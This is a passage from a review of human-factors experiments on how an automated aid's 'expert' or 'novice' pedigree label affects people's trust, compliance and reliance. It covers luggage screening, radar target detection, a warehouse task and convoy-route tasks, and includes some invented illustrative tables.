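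The agreement in the second and third cases was therefore probably still first compliance, meaning that participants had not yet learned anything definite about the system's accuracy. For the same reason, the experiment does not test for a larger drop or a crossover. The results are compatible even with the claim in *Credibility and Computing Technology* that erroneous information undermines trust in a computer, "often forever", because that claim concerns errors that users recognise.

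People's behaviour before they see errors may not predict their behaviour afterwards. In five studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their payment to the algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. As Logg and colleagues point out, those who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than the human. But seeing the algorithm perform made participants less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the human. Participants also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants in the 1999 experiment might have lost confidence in the expert system just as quickly if someone had told them the correct sentence after the first case.

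## Madhavan and Wiegmann's pedigree experiments

Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann made the comparison that Dijkstra's 1999 experiment lacked. They presented both machine and human advisers as either experts or novices, so they could separate the effect of a machine's pedigree from the effect of its being a machine.

The experiments began as Madhavan's doctoral research at the University of Illinois, where Wiegmann chaired the committee. Madhavan (2005) reported two studies in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization of Decision Support Systems*, and the pair published them in *Human Factors* in 2007. In Study 1, people judged advisers from written descriptions alone. In Study 2, people screened luggage with an adviser's help and found out how often it was wrong.

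### What people expected from the descriptions

Participants in Study 1 rated their trust in the advisers and the advisers' reliability before receiving any advice.

Madhavan's later conference paper, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, gives some idea of what "novice" meant. It refers to the novice machines as newly developed aids and to the expert machines as "tried and true". A new luggage scanner may still be accurate, so its newness gives people a reason to be unsure about it, but less reason to expect failure than a statement that it often fails.

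Perceived reliability showed no reliable interaction between source and pedigree, so any advantage machines had over people was roughly the same for experts and novices. Trust was less uniform, and Madhavan contrasts Study 2, where participants always trusted machines more than people, with Study 1, where they did not.

The exception in Study 1 was probably the expert person. Madhavan attributes people's greater use of novice machines in Study 2 to a bias towards automation already seen in Study 1, so the novice machine was presumably rated well there. People could easily think that an expert machine is right at least as often as an expert person and still prefer to depend on the person, who can explain a decision and answer for it.

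### The luggage-screening task

According to Spain, participants in Study 2 tried to stop bags that contained contraband over 200 trials, with an adviser's diagnosis to help them. Madhavan and Wiegmann varied the adviser's source, pedigree and accuracy (70% or 90%) between groups, with two levels of each, making eight combinations. Over the task, an adviser with 70% accuracy makes about 60 errors and one with 90% accuracy makes about 20.

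Madhavan later ran a similar task in which participants saw an X-ray image of a cluttered bag for four seconds. They then read a text message stating whether the aid had found a knife, gave their own answer, and learned from the program whether they were right. In a task like this, people form an impression of the bag before they see the advice, so they can notice when the aid contradicts something they have clearly seen.

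In Study 2, participants trusted machines more than people and experts more than novices. They also depended more on the novice machine than on the novice person, as expected from the Study 1 ratings.

According to Spain, pedigree significantly affected both compliance and reliance when the automated adviser was right 70% of the time. Participants at first complied more with the expert machine than with the novice machine. The difference faded as they learned how accurate the machine was, and by the end they complied more with the novice machine. Spain reports this change only for compliance, so it is unclear whether reliance followed the same pattern.

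The label's effect on perceived reliability depended on the machine's actual accuracy. Participants judged the expert machine to be more reliable than the novice machine when both were right 90% of the time, but less reliable when both were right 70% of the time. Since the two machines were equally accurate in each comparison, the label must have affected how people interpreted or remembered what they saw.

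### Expert machine against expert person, and against novice machine

Madhavan and Spain both report lower compliance with the expert machine, but Madhavan's comparison varies the source of the advice while Spain's varies the pedigree. Madhavan's abstract reports a significant drop in compliance with and reliance on the expert machine relative to the expert person. Spain reports that participants ended up complying less with the expert machine than with the novice machine.

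We can only tell whether an expert label makes a machine's errors more damaging by comparing the two machines. These invented figures for compliance at the end of the task show why.

| Adviser | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert person | 70% | 70% |
| Expert machine | 60% | 60% |
| Novice machine | 50% | 65% |
| Novice person | 45% | 45% |

Both patterns fit Madhavan's abstract, because in both, people follow the expert machine less than the expert person and the novice machine more than the novice person. But people follow the expert machine less than the novice machine only in pattern B, so the abstract is consistent with a crossover but isn't evidence for one.

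The evidence for pattern B comes from Spain's second-hand account, but Madhavan sat on Spain's dissertation committee and so had an opportunity to correct it. Spain also used the result to predict that compliance with an expert aid would decline faster than compliance with a novice aid. But Spain attributes the result to "additional analyses" and gives no compliance rates or test for the difference at the end of the task, so the account is better evidence for the direction of the reversal than for its size.

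Madhavan's comparison with the expert person suggests that people weren't simply reacting to a false claim of expertise. The expert person made the same claim as the expert machine and was no more accurate, yet people continued to follow the person more.

One explanation is the perfect automation schema, which applies to machines and not to people. People may also find it easier to excuse a person, who could have been tired or distracted, than a machine that is supposed to work the same way every time. But the novice machine was also a machine, and people were still following it at the end. The schema can explain this only if they expected more of the expert machine, as Spain assumes.

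### A larger drop and a crossover

If compliance with the expert machine starts higher than compliance with the novice machine but finishes lower, it must have fallen further or risen less. These invented figures illustrate several ways this could happen.

| What happens | Expert machine | Novice machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both fall | 80% to 55% | 65% to 60% |
| Expert falls, novice rises | 75% to 60% | 55% to 65% |
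| Novice rises, expert barely changes | 70% to 67% | 50% to 70% |

Each row shows a crossover, but in the last one the errors hardly reduce compliance with the expert machine, and the crossover comes mostly from people finding the novice machine better than they expected. Spain's account makes this last pattern unlikely, because it describes a decline in compliance with the expert machine. Spain also cites the experiment as evidence that compliance falls more for expert systems than for novice ones as people learn a system's true accuracy. If Spain is right, Study 2 found both a larger drop for the expert label and a crossover in compliance with the less accurate machine.

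At 70% accuracy, participants also rated the novice machine as more reliable than the expert one, but they gave no starting estimate, so how far perceived reliability fell is unknown. Trust showed no sign of a similar reversal. Participants trusted experts more than novices overall, but that average covers people and machines at both levels of accuracy and could hide a reversal for the less accurate machine. Spain noted in 2009 that researchers had yet to measure directly whether trust in an expert system falls faster.

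The expert label's early advantage could have disappeared quickly. An aid that is right 70% of the time makes an average of six errors in its first 20 trials, while one that is right 90% of the time has only about a 1% chance of making six or more. Participants who took "expert" to mean about 90% accuracy would have had good reason to doubt the label within a few minutes.

Learning explains why the advantage faded, but it would explain the reversal only if people were less sure of their expectations of the expert machine than of the novice one. They were probably surer of what to expect from a "tried and true" machine, since people have no track record by which to judge a newly developed one.

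People might instead have given extra weight to every error by the expert machine, but this should have lowered its ratings at 90% accuracy too. If they counted each of its errors twice, their estimate of its accuracy would move towards 82%, while their estimate for the novice machine would move towards 90%. Yet participants rated the expert machine as more reliable at 90%. The 200 trials may have been too few for the extra weight to overcome a high starting expectation.

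The results fit better with the idea that participants eventually stopped believing the label. A good but imperfect expert might make 20 errors in 200 trials, but not 60, and someone who decides that a machine has been oversold may suspect that it is worse than one described as a novice from the start. Researchers could test this directly by asking participants, at several points in the task, whether they still believe the description they read.

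### Was the lower compliance a mistake?

Spain concludes that presenting a system as an expert raises expectations and makes it harder for people to match their trust to what the system can do. But people who comply less may still be matching their trust correctly, depending on how often the machine's alarms were right, which in turn depends on how many bags contained contraband.

In Madhavan's later experiment, 20% of the bags contained a knife. If 20% of the bags in Study 2 also contained contraband, and the machine was equally accurate for bags with and without contraband, its record over 200 bags would have looked like this:

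| | 70% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 76 | 52 |
| Alarms that were right | 28 (37%) | 36 (69%) |
| Silences | 124 | 148 |
| Silences that were right | 112 (90%) | 144 (97%) |

Nearly two-thirds of the less accurate machine's alarms would have been false, so a perfect screener would comply with only 37% of them. Participants who complied more with the novice machine at the end of the task may therefore have stopped more harmless bags. Losing faith in the expert machine could have brought people closer to the right level of compliance, even if they then underestimated the machine.

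Compliance in the later experiment suggests that people do tend to follow too many alarms in this kind of task. Participants complied with 57% of alarms when the aid was 70% accurate and with 65% when it was 90% accurate. Under the assumptions in the table, the share of correct alarms rose by 32 percentage points, but compliance rose by only 8.

Participants in that experiment also relied too little on the aid when it was silent. Reliance was 68% at the lower accuracy and 85% at the higher accuracy, compared with 90% and 97% for a perfect screener. Together, the compliance and reliance rates imply that participants with the less accurate aid reported a knife in roughly 80 of 200 bags, although only 40 contained one, so some of their apparent compliance was probably a general readiness to report knives.

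The same could be true of people who used the novice machine in Study 2. Calculating *d′* and *c* for each group would show whether the participants who complied more were also better at picking out the correct alarms. Without those figures, we know from the crossover which machine people followed more, but not which label led to better screening.

### Easy errors and the novice label

Madhavan makes a seemingly opposite claim in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, that people who used novice-labelled aids were "likely more sensitive" to easy errors because they expected too little of new technology. An easy error is one in which the aid misses a target that the person can easily see. Madhavan adds that this possibly left their trust less well matched to the aid's performance than that of people who used expert-labelled aids. Spain, by contrast, says that people in the same research seemed more forgiving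 of the novice machine's errors.

Madhavan credits the claim to Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). The claim probably refers to the pedigree experiments, because it mentions aids framed as "novices", and people saw an adviser make errors only in Study 2. The known manipulations in that study were source, pedigree and overall accuracy. Spain does not indicate that the experimenters controlled whether the errors fell on easy or difficult bags.

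Two earlier experiments did control this. Spain reports that Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that errors on tasks people find easy damaged trust more than errors on difficult tasks. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and the errors could be misses or false alarms.

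People who had seen the aid err on easy trials later distrusted it and disagreed with it on difficult ones. This reaction is harmful because people need the most help on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. The experimenters suggested telling people about an aid's specific limitations so that they could better judge when it was more accurate than they were.

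These experiments are good evidence that easy errors matter, but they were about the difficulty of the errors, not expert or novice labels. The claim that a novice label makes people more sensitive to easy errors seems to combine their result with the pedigree research. Madhavan qualifies the claim with "likely" and "possibly", which suggests that it is an interpretation of the earlier work rather than a measured result.

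The claim conflicts more with Spain's explanation than with the reported behaviour. Spain thinks high expectations make errors more damaging, while Madhavan suggests low expectations can. Both could be right about different errors. An easy miss should mainly make people doubt the aid when it is silent, which reduces reliance, but the crossover Spain describes was in compliance. People could have become wary when the novice machine was silent while still following its alarms.

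The plausibility of the two explanations also depends on the machine's accuracy. At 90%, participants rated the novice machine as less reliable than an expert machine with the same record, as one would expect if they took each of its few errors as proof of inexperience. At 70%, they rated the novice machine as more reliable, which is hard to reconcile with greater sensitivity to its errors. Experimenters could decide between the explanations by giving each label to an aid that misses the same easy targets, then measuring reliance on the trials that follow.

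### Why ratings and behaviour differed

The ratings in Study 1 are fairly consistent with the behaviour at the start of Study 2. People expected a good deal from machines, and at first they complied more with the expert machine than with the novice machine. Their behaviour diverged from the ratings later, once they had seen the machine's errors. People rating an adviser they haven't used have only its description to go on, but after 200 bags that description is a small part of what they know.

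The preference for machines over people also persisted more when both were labeled novices than when both were labeled experts. Participants continued to depend more on the novice machine than on the novice person, perhaps because they expected little of either and still thought well of machines in general. They may have expected the expert machine to be more accurate than the expert person, in which case the same number of errors would have disappointed them more.

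Participants in Study 2 could also compare the adviser with themselves. Each time they disagreed with it, they had to decide whether it was better than they were, which people rating a written description don't have to do. Their confidence in their own screening may also have grown with practice. If so, an expert machine that missed an obvious knife would lose influence both because it seemed worse and because the screener felt more competent.

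The results of the two questionnaire measures also differed between the studies. Perceived reliability depended on the combination of source and pedigree in Study 2 but not in Study 1, and trust was consistently higher for machines only in Study 2. One possible reason is that people used the errors they had seen to revise their estimates of accuracy, while their trust ratings went back to reflecting a general liking for machines. A researcher who had collected only trust ratings in Study 2 could have missed people's reaction to the expert machine's errors.

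### Missing comparisons and simulated bags

Study 2 compared an expert label with a novice label but had no group that used an unlabelled machine. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, later compared the same two labels on a single aid, also without an unlabelled version. When the novice machine does better, there is therefore no way to tell whether the expert label harmed one machine or the novice label protected the other.

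Madhavan's later experiment suggests that a modest description can help an automated aid. Forty students screened 400 bags, using a 70% accurate aid for half of the task and a 90% accurate aid for the other half. One group learned only that an automated aid would assist them. The other group read a description of the aid's development and functions, based on the 2007 description, and learned that the system was recent and its credibility was not yet established.

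The group that read the description trusted the aid more, with an average rating of 6.90 against 5.59. When the aid was 70% accurate, they also relied on it more (74% against 63%). Their compliance was also higher (62% against 55%). The paper treats this difference as an effect, although it did not meet the paper's 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

Participants evidently did not treat "new and unproven" as a warning to ignore the machine. Madhavan suggests that knowing about the system's functions gave them a feeling of control and understanding. The experiment varied both the amount of information and the claim about credibility, so it cannot show which mattered. But it makes it plausible that the novice description in Study 2 led people to think more highly of the machine than they would have with no description.

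The results are also hard to interpret because the labels implied different levels of accuracy. A machine that is right 70% of the time may be believable as a new product but not as an established expert. The crossover at 70% could then be a reaction to an obviously false description, and a milder claim of expertise might not have produced it. Measuring how accurate people expected the machine to be under each description, and then setting its accuracy equally far below both expectations, would help separate reactions to errors from reactions to a misleading description.

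The stakes are also lower for students in a simulation than for airport screeners. A student who ignores a correct alarm sees a message on the screen, while a screener who does so may let a weapon onto an aircraft. Higher stakes could lead screeners to keep complying with an aid they no longer trust, so a crossover in their opinions of it might not appear in their behaviour. Higher stakes could also lead them to examine each image more carefully and pay less attention to the aid's reputation from the start.

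Contraband is also much rarer in real luggage than in an experiment. Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains a knife, and a machine correctly classifies 70% of bags with knives and 70% of bags without them. Only about one alarm in 430 would be correct. Almost every alarm screeners saw would be false, so compliance would probably be low under either label.

The machine's misses would be harder to notice, because nobody tells screeners when a bag they cleared contained a knife. According to Madhavan, screeners also have only four to six seconds to decide about a bag, and most enhance the image just once, using a familiar technique. The effect of an expert label could last much longer under these conditions than it did in Study 2.

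## Later experiments that changed only the description of the aid

Two later projects gave people identical aids with different descriptions, and neither reproduced the crossover that Madhavan and Wiegmann found in 2007. Spain compared an expert label with a novice label on a military target-detection task. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, gave people high or low expectations of a program that helped run a warehouse. In both, the more flattering description raised compliance, at least at first, but there was no reliable sign that people ended up following the praised aid less than the other.

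### One program with two descriptions

Spain recruited 115 students and excluded nine who gave the same answer throughout. Of the remaining 106, 26 worked alone and 80 had help from a detection program. Half of those 80 were told the program was called CONTRAST DETECTOR, and the other half SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR. The task had 192 trials, half with moderately noisy radar images and half with images so noisy that targets were very hard to see. The program gave no advice on a quarter of the trials. On the others, it indicated that a target could be present and showed a confidence level. After each trial, participants learned whether their own answer was right.

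The two descriptions covered the same points in the same order:

| | CONTRAST DETECTOR | SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Novice" aid | "Expert" aid |
| Technology | Builds on the past 10 years of target detection | Builds on the same technology but "far exceeds" it |
| Maker | Small technical college in the Midwest | The nation's top military research firm |
| Database of weapons and targets | Limited | Extensive |
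| Algorithms | "Relatively ineffective" | "Highly effective" |
| Test results | Below military standards | Set the standard for such systems |
| Use | Defense Department is considering limited field tests | Defense Department already uses it in the Middle East |

Spain had pilot readers compare the language and length of each pair of lines, and rewrote the pair about technology after the readers judged it poorly matched. Differences in readability are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

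Participants also had little chance to forget the label. Before starting, they had to answer five questions correctly, including questions about whether the program was a novice or an expert and whether the military was using it. A version of the program's name then appeared on the screen with its advice. A label might have much less effect on people who skim a manufacturer's brochure once, weeks before using a product.

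### Pedigree mixed with stated performance

Several lines in the table describe the program's background, such as who made it and where it is used, while the lines about algorithms and test results describe how well it performs. Someone who reads that a program's algorithms are "relatively ineffective" has a direct reason to ignore its advice, even if they don't care that it came from a small technical college.

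Because the two kinds of claim always varied together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from each. People may have cared a great deal about the maker, or they may have ignored the maker and believed the test results. Believing the results would be an ordinary response to information about accuracy, even though that information was false for at least one group.

A run of wrong answers can disprove a claim that an aid's algorithms are highly effective, so any advantage the aid gains from that claim might fade as people gain experience. An advantage based on origin, such as a claim that a famous research firm wrote the algorithms, might last longer because wrong answers don't disprove the claim.

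An experiment would need four descriptions to separate the effect of the maker's reputation from that of the test results, with each maker paired once with good results and once with poor ones. If people followed the college's program as readily as the research firm's when the test results were the same, the maker's reputation would have had no effect of its own.

### Higher trust, more compliance and more false alarms

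The expert label raised nearly every measure of trust and compliance that Spain took:

| Measure | Expert label | Novice label |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| Later trust in the system (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 2.84 |
| Trust in each diagnosis (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Perceived reliability | 57% | 50% |
| Compliance | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.17 | −0.03 |

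All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in perceived reliability, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The label accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people in trust before they had tried the program, but only 6% to 8% of the variation in later trust, compliance, false alarms and bias.

Spain also found that aided participants were no more sensitive than those working alone, with an average *d′* of 0.29 against 0.31.

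This result probably understates the program's usefulness. Spain reports *d′* separately for each level of the program's confidence, and the overall figure is close to the average of those values. Averaging this way leaves out the information in the confidence level itself. Someone who always answered yes when the program was 75% confident and no when it was 25% confident would be right on 75% of those trials, but would get no credit for telling images apart, because they would give the same answer to every image within each level.

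The scores suggest that people could have made better use of the program. Participants started with 100 points, gained one for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. If the count restarted for each set of 96 images, someone who ignored the images and relied only on the program's confidence would have finished with 124 points on average. Aided participants averaged 127 with the clearer images but only 109 with the noisier ones, 15 points less than they could have expected by ignoring the images.

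The expert group's extra compliance could have improved its score on some trials, which complicates Spain's finding that people complied too much with the expert program. When the images were very noisy and the program was 75% confident, the expert group reported a target on 82% of trials, although only 75% contained one. A person who cannot see the target does best on these trials by answering yes every time, which is right 75% of the time. Answering yes on a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. The extra compliance would have made no difference to the score at 50% confidence, and would have lowered it at 25%.

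### A stronger effect when images were unclear

The label seems to have mattered most when people could not judge the image for themselves. In the dissertation, the expert group complied with the program more on noisier images than on clearer ones when its confidence was 50% or 75%. The novice group showed no such reliable pattern.

Spain and Bliss compared the labels directly within each kind of image, using the same task with 41 students. With the clearer images, the label had no reliable effect on compliance. With the noisier images, they found these rates:

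| Program's confidence | Expert label | Novice label |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 42% |
| 50% | 66% | 53% |
| 75% | 85% | 74% |

The difference was clear when the program was 50% confident, borderline at 75% (p = 0.05) and not reliable at 25%. False alarms followed a similar pattern, rising at 50% confidence from 58% under the novice label to 68% under the expert label.

The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts this pattern, but the results may not be independent confirmation of the dissertation. Both studies tested students at the same university, at around the same time and with the same program, so some people may have been in both samples. The descriptions also had the same confound, because participants in the smaller study read about the program's test scores as well as its technology.

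### A narrower gap in trust

Before using the program, the expert-label group rated their trust 1.18 points higher than the novice-label group did, but the gap later narrowed to 0.47 points. Average trust fell by 1.51 points under the expert label and by 0.80 under the novice label, so the expert-label group lost more trust but still trusted the program more.

The two trust scores were measured slightly differently. Both questionnaires used the same seven-point scale and had items on whether the program was dependable, reliable and trustworthy, whether the user had faith in its diagnoses, and whether the user felt comfortable with it. The first also had items on integrity and consistency, which the second replaced with items on competence, predictability and credibility. The second score also combines two ratings, one from halfway through the task and one from the end.

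The change of questions probably doesn't explain the narrower gap. Both groups answered the same new questions, so these would have to be less sensitive to the label than the old ones. But the new questions asked about competence and credibility, which an expert label implies, so if anything they should have widened the gap.

Spain did not test whether the gap had narrowed, but a rough check using the published statistics indicates that the narrowing was probably not due to chance. The gap shrank by 0.71 points. The standard error of that change is about 0.32 if people's earlier and later ratings were unrelated, and smaller if people who began with more trust also tended to finish with more.

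Ordinary learning, as in the simple Beta model, would also narrow the gap and produce a larger drop under the expert label, so this pattern doesn't show that people judged the expert program's errors more harshly.

### Predictions about change over time

Spain had expected trust as well as compliance to fall faster under the expert label, and high stated confidence to reduce the decline. Spain tested these predictions by looking for a three-way interaction between label, confidence and session, which was not significant for either trust (F = 1.50) or compliance (F = 0.36).

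The two-way interaction between label and session tests whether trust and compliance fell faster under the expert label. The absence of a three-way interaction does not by itself rule this out, since the fall could be equally fast at every level of confidence. Spain later ran broader analyses of trust and compliance and listed the significant interactions, which did not include the interaction between label and session for either measure. Trust and compliance declined over the sessions, but apparently at a similar rate in both groups.

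The way these analyses divide up time makes them less sensitive to gradual change. Participants worked through two sets of 96 trials, one for each kind of image, but the analyses compare three "sessions" that each include both kinds. The sessions therefore appear to be the early, middle and late parts of each set. If so, the "early" figure combines people's first trials with trials from the start of the second set, when they had already seen 96 images. This would partly hide any loss of faith in the expert program between the first trial and the last.

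In an exploratory analysis, the interaction between image quality, session and label was significant for compliance (p = 0.02), so the label's effect seems to have changed differently over time for clear and noisy images. People might have abandoned the expert program faster when they could see its mistakes, but the opposite is also possible because Spain did no follow-up test to establish the direction.

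The result could also be a fluke. The analysis tested four interactions involving both label and session. If none of these effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching the 0.05 threshold would be about 19%. Spain also writes that participants trusted and complied with the expert program more over the whole experiment, which does not support a crossover.

### Errors that were hard to recognise

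Spain's program never gave a definite yes or no, only a level of confidence that matched the real odds. Over the whole task, the 144 trials with advice break down as follows:

| Program's confidence | Target present | No target |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 36 |
| 50% | 24 | 24 |
| 75% | 36 | 12 |

How often the program was wrong depends on what counts as an error. If every warning without a target is an error, it was wrong on half of the trials. If people took 25% to mean "probably no target", it was wrong on 24 of the 96 trials at 25% or 75%, and favored neither answer on the rest. If people judged it as they would a weather forecaster, it was never wrong, because targets appeared exactly as often as its percentages implied.

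Many participants told Spain that they relied on the program only when it was 75% confident, because they thought it was wrong at the lower levels. They seem to have treated low confidence as a sign of poor ability rather than adopting the forecaster's standard. The average estimates of the program's reliability, 57% and 50%, are also closest to what people would get by treating every warning as an alarm.

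The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether errors are more damaging to an expert. A luggage scanner is plainly wrong if it reports no knife in a bag that contains one, but no single image can show that a program was wrong to put the chance of a target at 50%. Spain suggests that people may have judged the program less severely because its confidence ratings gave them more information than a simple "present" or "absent".

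### High, low and standard expectations

Mayer and colleagues used an aid whose errors were much clearer. They first tested how much a description could change people's expectations. They asked 53 students how often automated systems in general work as intended, then gave them either a favourable or an unfavourable description of a warehouse system and asked about that system. Expected performance rose from 90% to 95% with the favourable description and fell from 87% to 72% with the unfavourable one.

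The bad description had about three times the effect of the good one. This supports the suspicion that an expert label adds little to what people already expect of computers. The comparison is imperfect because some students said they were thinking of familiar technology, such as cash machines, when they gave their first estimate.

In the main experiment, 60 younger adults and 60 older adults matched the codes on incoming packages while an automated system monitored trucks being loaded and was supposed to alert them when a truck was full. They could look inside the truck themselves, but this interrupted the package task. Participants lost points for sending off a truck too early or letting it overload. The system's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others.

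One group read a favourable description of the system as a well-proven product from a company with decades of experience that would make "no performance errors". Another read an unfavourable description of it as an untested prototype from a newer company that would perform poorly. A third, "standard" group read only that the system was very reliable but might make errors, with an explanation of false alarms and misses. The system was right on 90% of the first 120 trucks and 60% of the last 40.

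Younger adults complied more in the first block of 40 trucks if they had read the favourable description. These are their average compliance rates while the system was 90% reliable:

| Description | Trucks 1–40 | Trucks 41–80 | Trucks 81–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High expectations | 70.0% | 62.1% | 58.0% |
| Low expectations | 54.3% | 46.6% | 47.5% |
| Standard | 49.0% | 54.6% | 54.3% |

The first column comes from the reported differences between groups and the overall average, because the group averages printed for that block don't agree with the other figures.

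Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effect of expectations had disappeared by the second block, because the difference between the three groups was no longer significant. But the gap between the high and low groups hardly changed, from 15.8 points in the first block to 15.5 in the second. The main change was that the standard group complied more. With 20 people in each group and very large differences between individuals, the 95% confidence interval for the second gap runs from roughly −5 to 36 points, so the data are compatible with either no remaining effect or one that did not shrink.

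The descriptions affected older adults less. Their overall dependence in the first block differed by about five points between the high and low groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that people react worse to an aid's errors when they have been told it will make none. Participants in the high-expectation group had read that the system would make no errors. It made about four in the first block and 16 in the last, when its reliability fell to 60%. Expectations had no significant effect in either age group in that last block.

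The system's actual record affected compliance more with each block. In the first block, younger adults whose system never gave a false alarm complied 21 points more than those whose system's only errors were false alarms. The difference grew to 31 points in the second block, 37 in the third and 45 in the last. People were learning which alerts they could depend on, regardless of what they had read about the company.

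Members of the standard group had learned how the system could go wrong, so the group is not a neutral baseline. They expected about as much of the system as the high group did, but in the first block younger adults in the standard group depended on it the least. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the explanation of errors helped participants notice errors and so led them to underestimate the system. If so, a short warning about types of error can affect behaviour as much as a story about the manufacturer.

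### What each description varied

None of these experiments isolates pedigree completely. They combine it with different amounts of information about performance:

| Experiment | Claims about origin or standing | Claims about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Maker, technology, database, military use | Effectiveness of algorithms, test results |
| Spain and Bliss | Advanced or obsolete technology | Test scores |
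| Mayer and colleagues, high and low | Company history, proven product or prototype | Test results, expected errors |
| Mayer and colleagues, standard | None | Very reliable, but errors possible |
| Madhavan's later luggage study | Recent system, credibility not yet established | None |

Mayer and colleagues come closest to manipulating stated performance directly, since they told one group to expect no errors. Spain also describes a luggage-screening experiment by Merritt and Ilgen (2008) in which participants read either that a detector was accurate and dependable or that it was inaccurate and prone to breakdowns. These descriptions varied stated performance but gave the detector no pedigree, so the results show that people respond to what they read about accuracy but do not establish that they respond to an expert's reputation.

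An aid's etiquette, meaning how it communicates with its user, is another influence that researchers need to separate from its pedigree. Etiquette includes, for example, whether the aid interrupts or sounds impatient. Spain and Madhavan (2009), in *The role of automation etiquette and pedigree in automation trust and dependence*, treated the two as separate factors. An aid could be polite or rude whether it was described as expert or novice. In the dissertation, the program's messages had the same form under both labels, so a difference in etiquette cannot account for the results.

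### Why the 2007 crossover did not reappear

The accuracy of the aids explains part of the difference. The 2007 crossover occurred with a machine that was right 70% of the time, and Mayer and colleagues report that the label had no effect on compliance or reliance in that experiment when the machine was right 90% of the time. Their own system was 90% reliable for three-quarters of the task, so the lack of a crossover in those blocks is consistent with the earlier result. Their first block is harder to reconcile with the 2007 experiment, because expectations had an effect there even though the system was 90% reliable. They suggest that their participants were too busy with the packages to learn how reliable the system was and so kept using the description.

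The final block, at 60%, was a better opportunity for a crossover. But it lasted only 40 trucks, and by then people had seen the system do mostly well on 120. Someone who had seen a system work well for an hour might reasonably treat a bad spell as temporary. In the luggage task, by contrast, the less accurate machine was poor from the beginning.

Feedback was available in all of these experiments, but the aid's errors were easier to recognize in some than in others. In a yes-or-no luggage task, a person who learns whether a bag contained a knife also learns whether the machine was right. Spain's participants learned whether a target had been present, but then had to judge how well a program that had given it a 25% chance had done. In the warehouse task, people who looked inside a truck could see an error, while those who didn't look found out when they lost points.

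Task difficulty could also have protected Spain's expert program. With the noisier images, people could barely tell targets from other objects, so they had no strong impression of their own for the program to contradict. Spain found that the program's confidence affected how trust and compliance declined only with the clearer images, and suggests that people noticed more of the program's easy errors in those images. Luggage screeners in Madhavan's later task had four seconds for each bag, compared with one second for each radar image. If the 2007 task was similar, its participants would have had more chances to notice when the machine missed something obvious.

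None of the experiments had much statistical power to detect a crossover late in the task. Spain planned the sample around a medium-sized effect, and detecting a change in the label's effect over time usually takes more people than detecting its average effect. Average compliance was six points higher under the expert label, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to eleven points. This is good evidence that compliance over the whole task was not higher under the novice label, but the experiment could have missed a small reversal in the final trials. The warehouse experiment could reliably detect a reversal among younger adults only if it was about 20 points or more.

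Low power and multiple tests could have affected the 2007 result as well. The reversal appeared at only one of two levels of accuracy. Mayer and colleagues write that the same experiment showed people relying on and complying with the expert machine less after it made errors, but they do not mention the novice machine overtaking it. A fair replication would use a machine that gives definite answers and is right 70% of the time from the start, with descriptions that differ only in who made it.

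## Experiments comparing machine advisers with human experts and novices

Spain and Mayer and colleagues compared one machine with another. A machine's advice often competes with a person's in practice, so other researchers have compared machine advisers with human experts and novices. People preferred the person in some of these experiments and the machine in others. Much of the difference in results comes from how much expertise the experimenters claimed for each adviser.

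### When a person and a machine disagree

In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided in mid-air. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, explains that automated systems had told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. One pilot descended, but the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of climbing.

Researchers have studied such conflicts with Convoy Leader, a computer task in which participants choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. The automated adviser is a map of past roadside bombs and areas of insurgent activity. Its recommendation is implicit: one route has the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommends a different route, using information gathered separately. Neither adviser recommends the third route.

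Lyons and Stokes (2012), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, ran the original experiment with 40 people and three levels of risk. According to Pearson and colleagues, participants relied more on the map when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues tested 126 students, who each made one decision, and found that those who perceived more risk trusted the officer more. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lyons and Stokes changed the risk and measured choices, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked people how much risk they perceived and how much they trusted each adviser.

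The task doesn't compare a person and a machine on equal terms, because the officer makes an explicit recommendation while participants have to interpret the map themselves. Participants who side with the officer may think he knows something the map doesn't show, which would be sensible even if they had no preference for human advice.

### Pedigree in the convoy task

*Who's the real expert here?* added pedigree to this task, using descriptions modelled on those of Madhavan and Wiegmann. The human and the automated adviser could each have a high or a low pedigree. A conference chapter on the experiment reports that 200 people made eight route decisions, and that the advisers disagreed in two of them.

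People tended to trust the human more, even when the machine seemed similar to an expert. They favoured the machine only when its pedigree was far greater than the human's. With two levels of pedigree for each adviser, the pattern is roughly this:

| Human's pedigree | Machine's pedigree | Favoured adviser |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Human |
| Low | Low | Human |
| High | Low | Human |
| Low | High | Machine |

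One way to read the pattern is that people add a bonus, *b*, to whatever expertise they attribute to the human. They side with the human when:

*E*(human) + *b* > *E*(machine)

People favoured the human adviser when both advisers had the same claimed expertise, but could favour the machine when its claimed expertise was high and the human's was low. The bonus people gave an adviser for being human must therefore be greater than zero but smaller than the difference between high and low claimed expertise.

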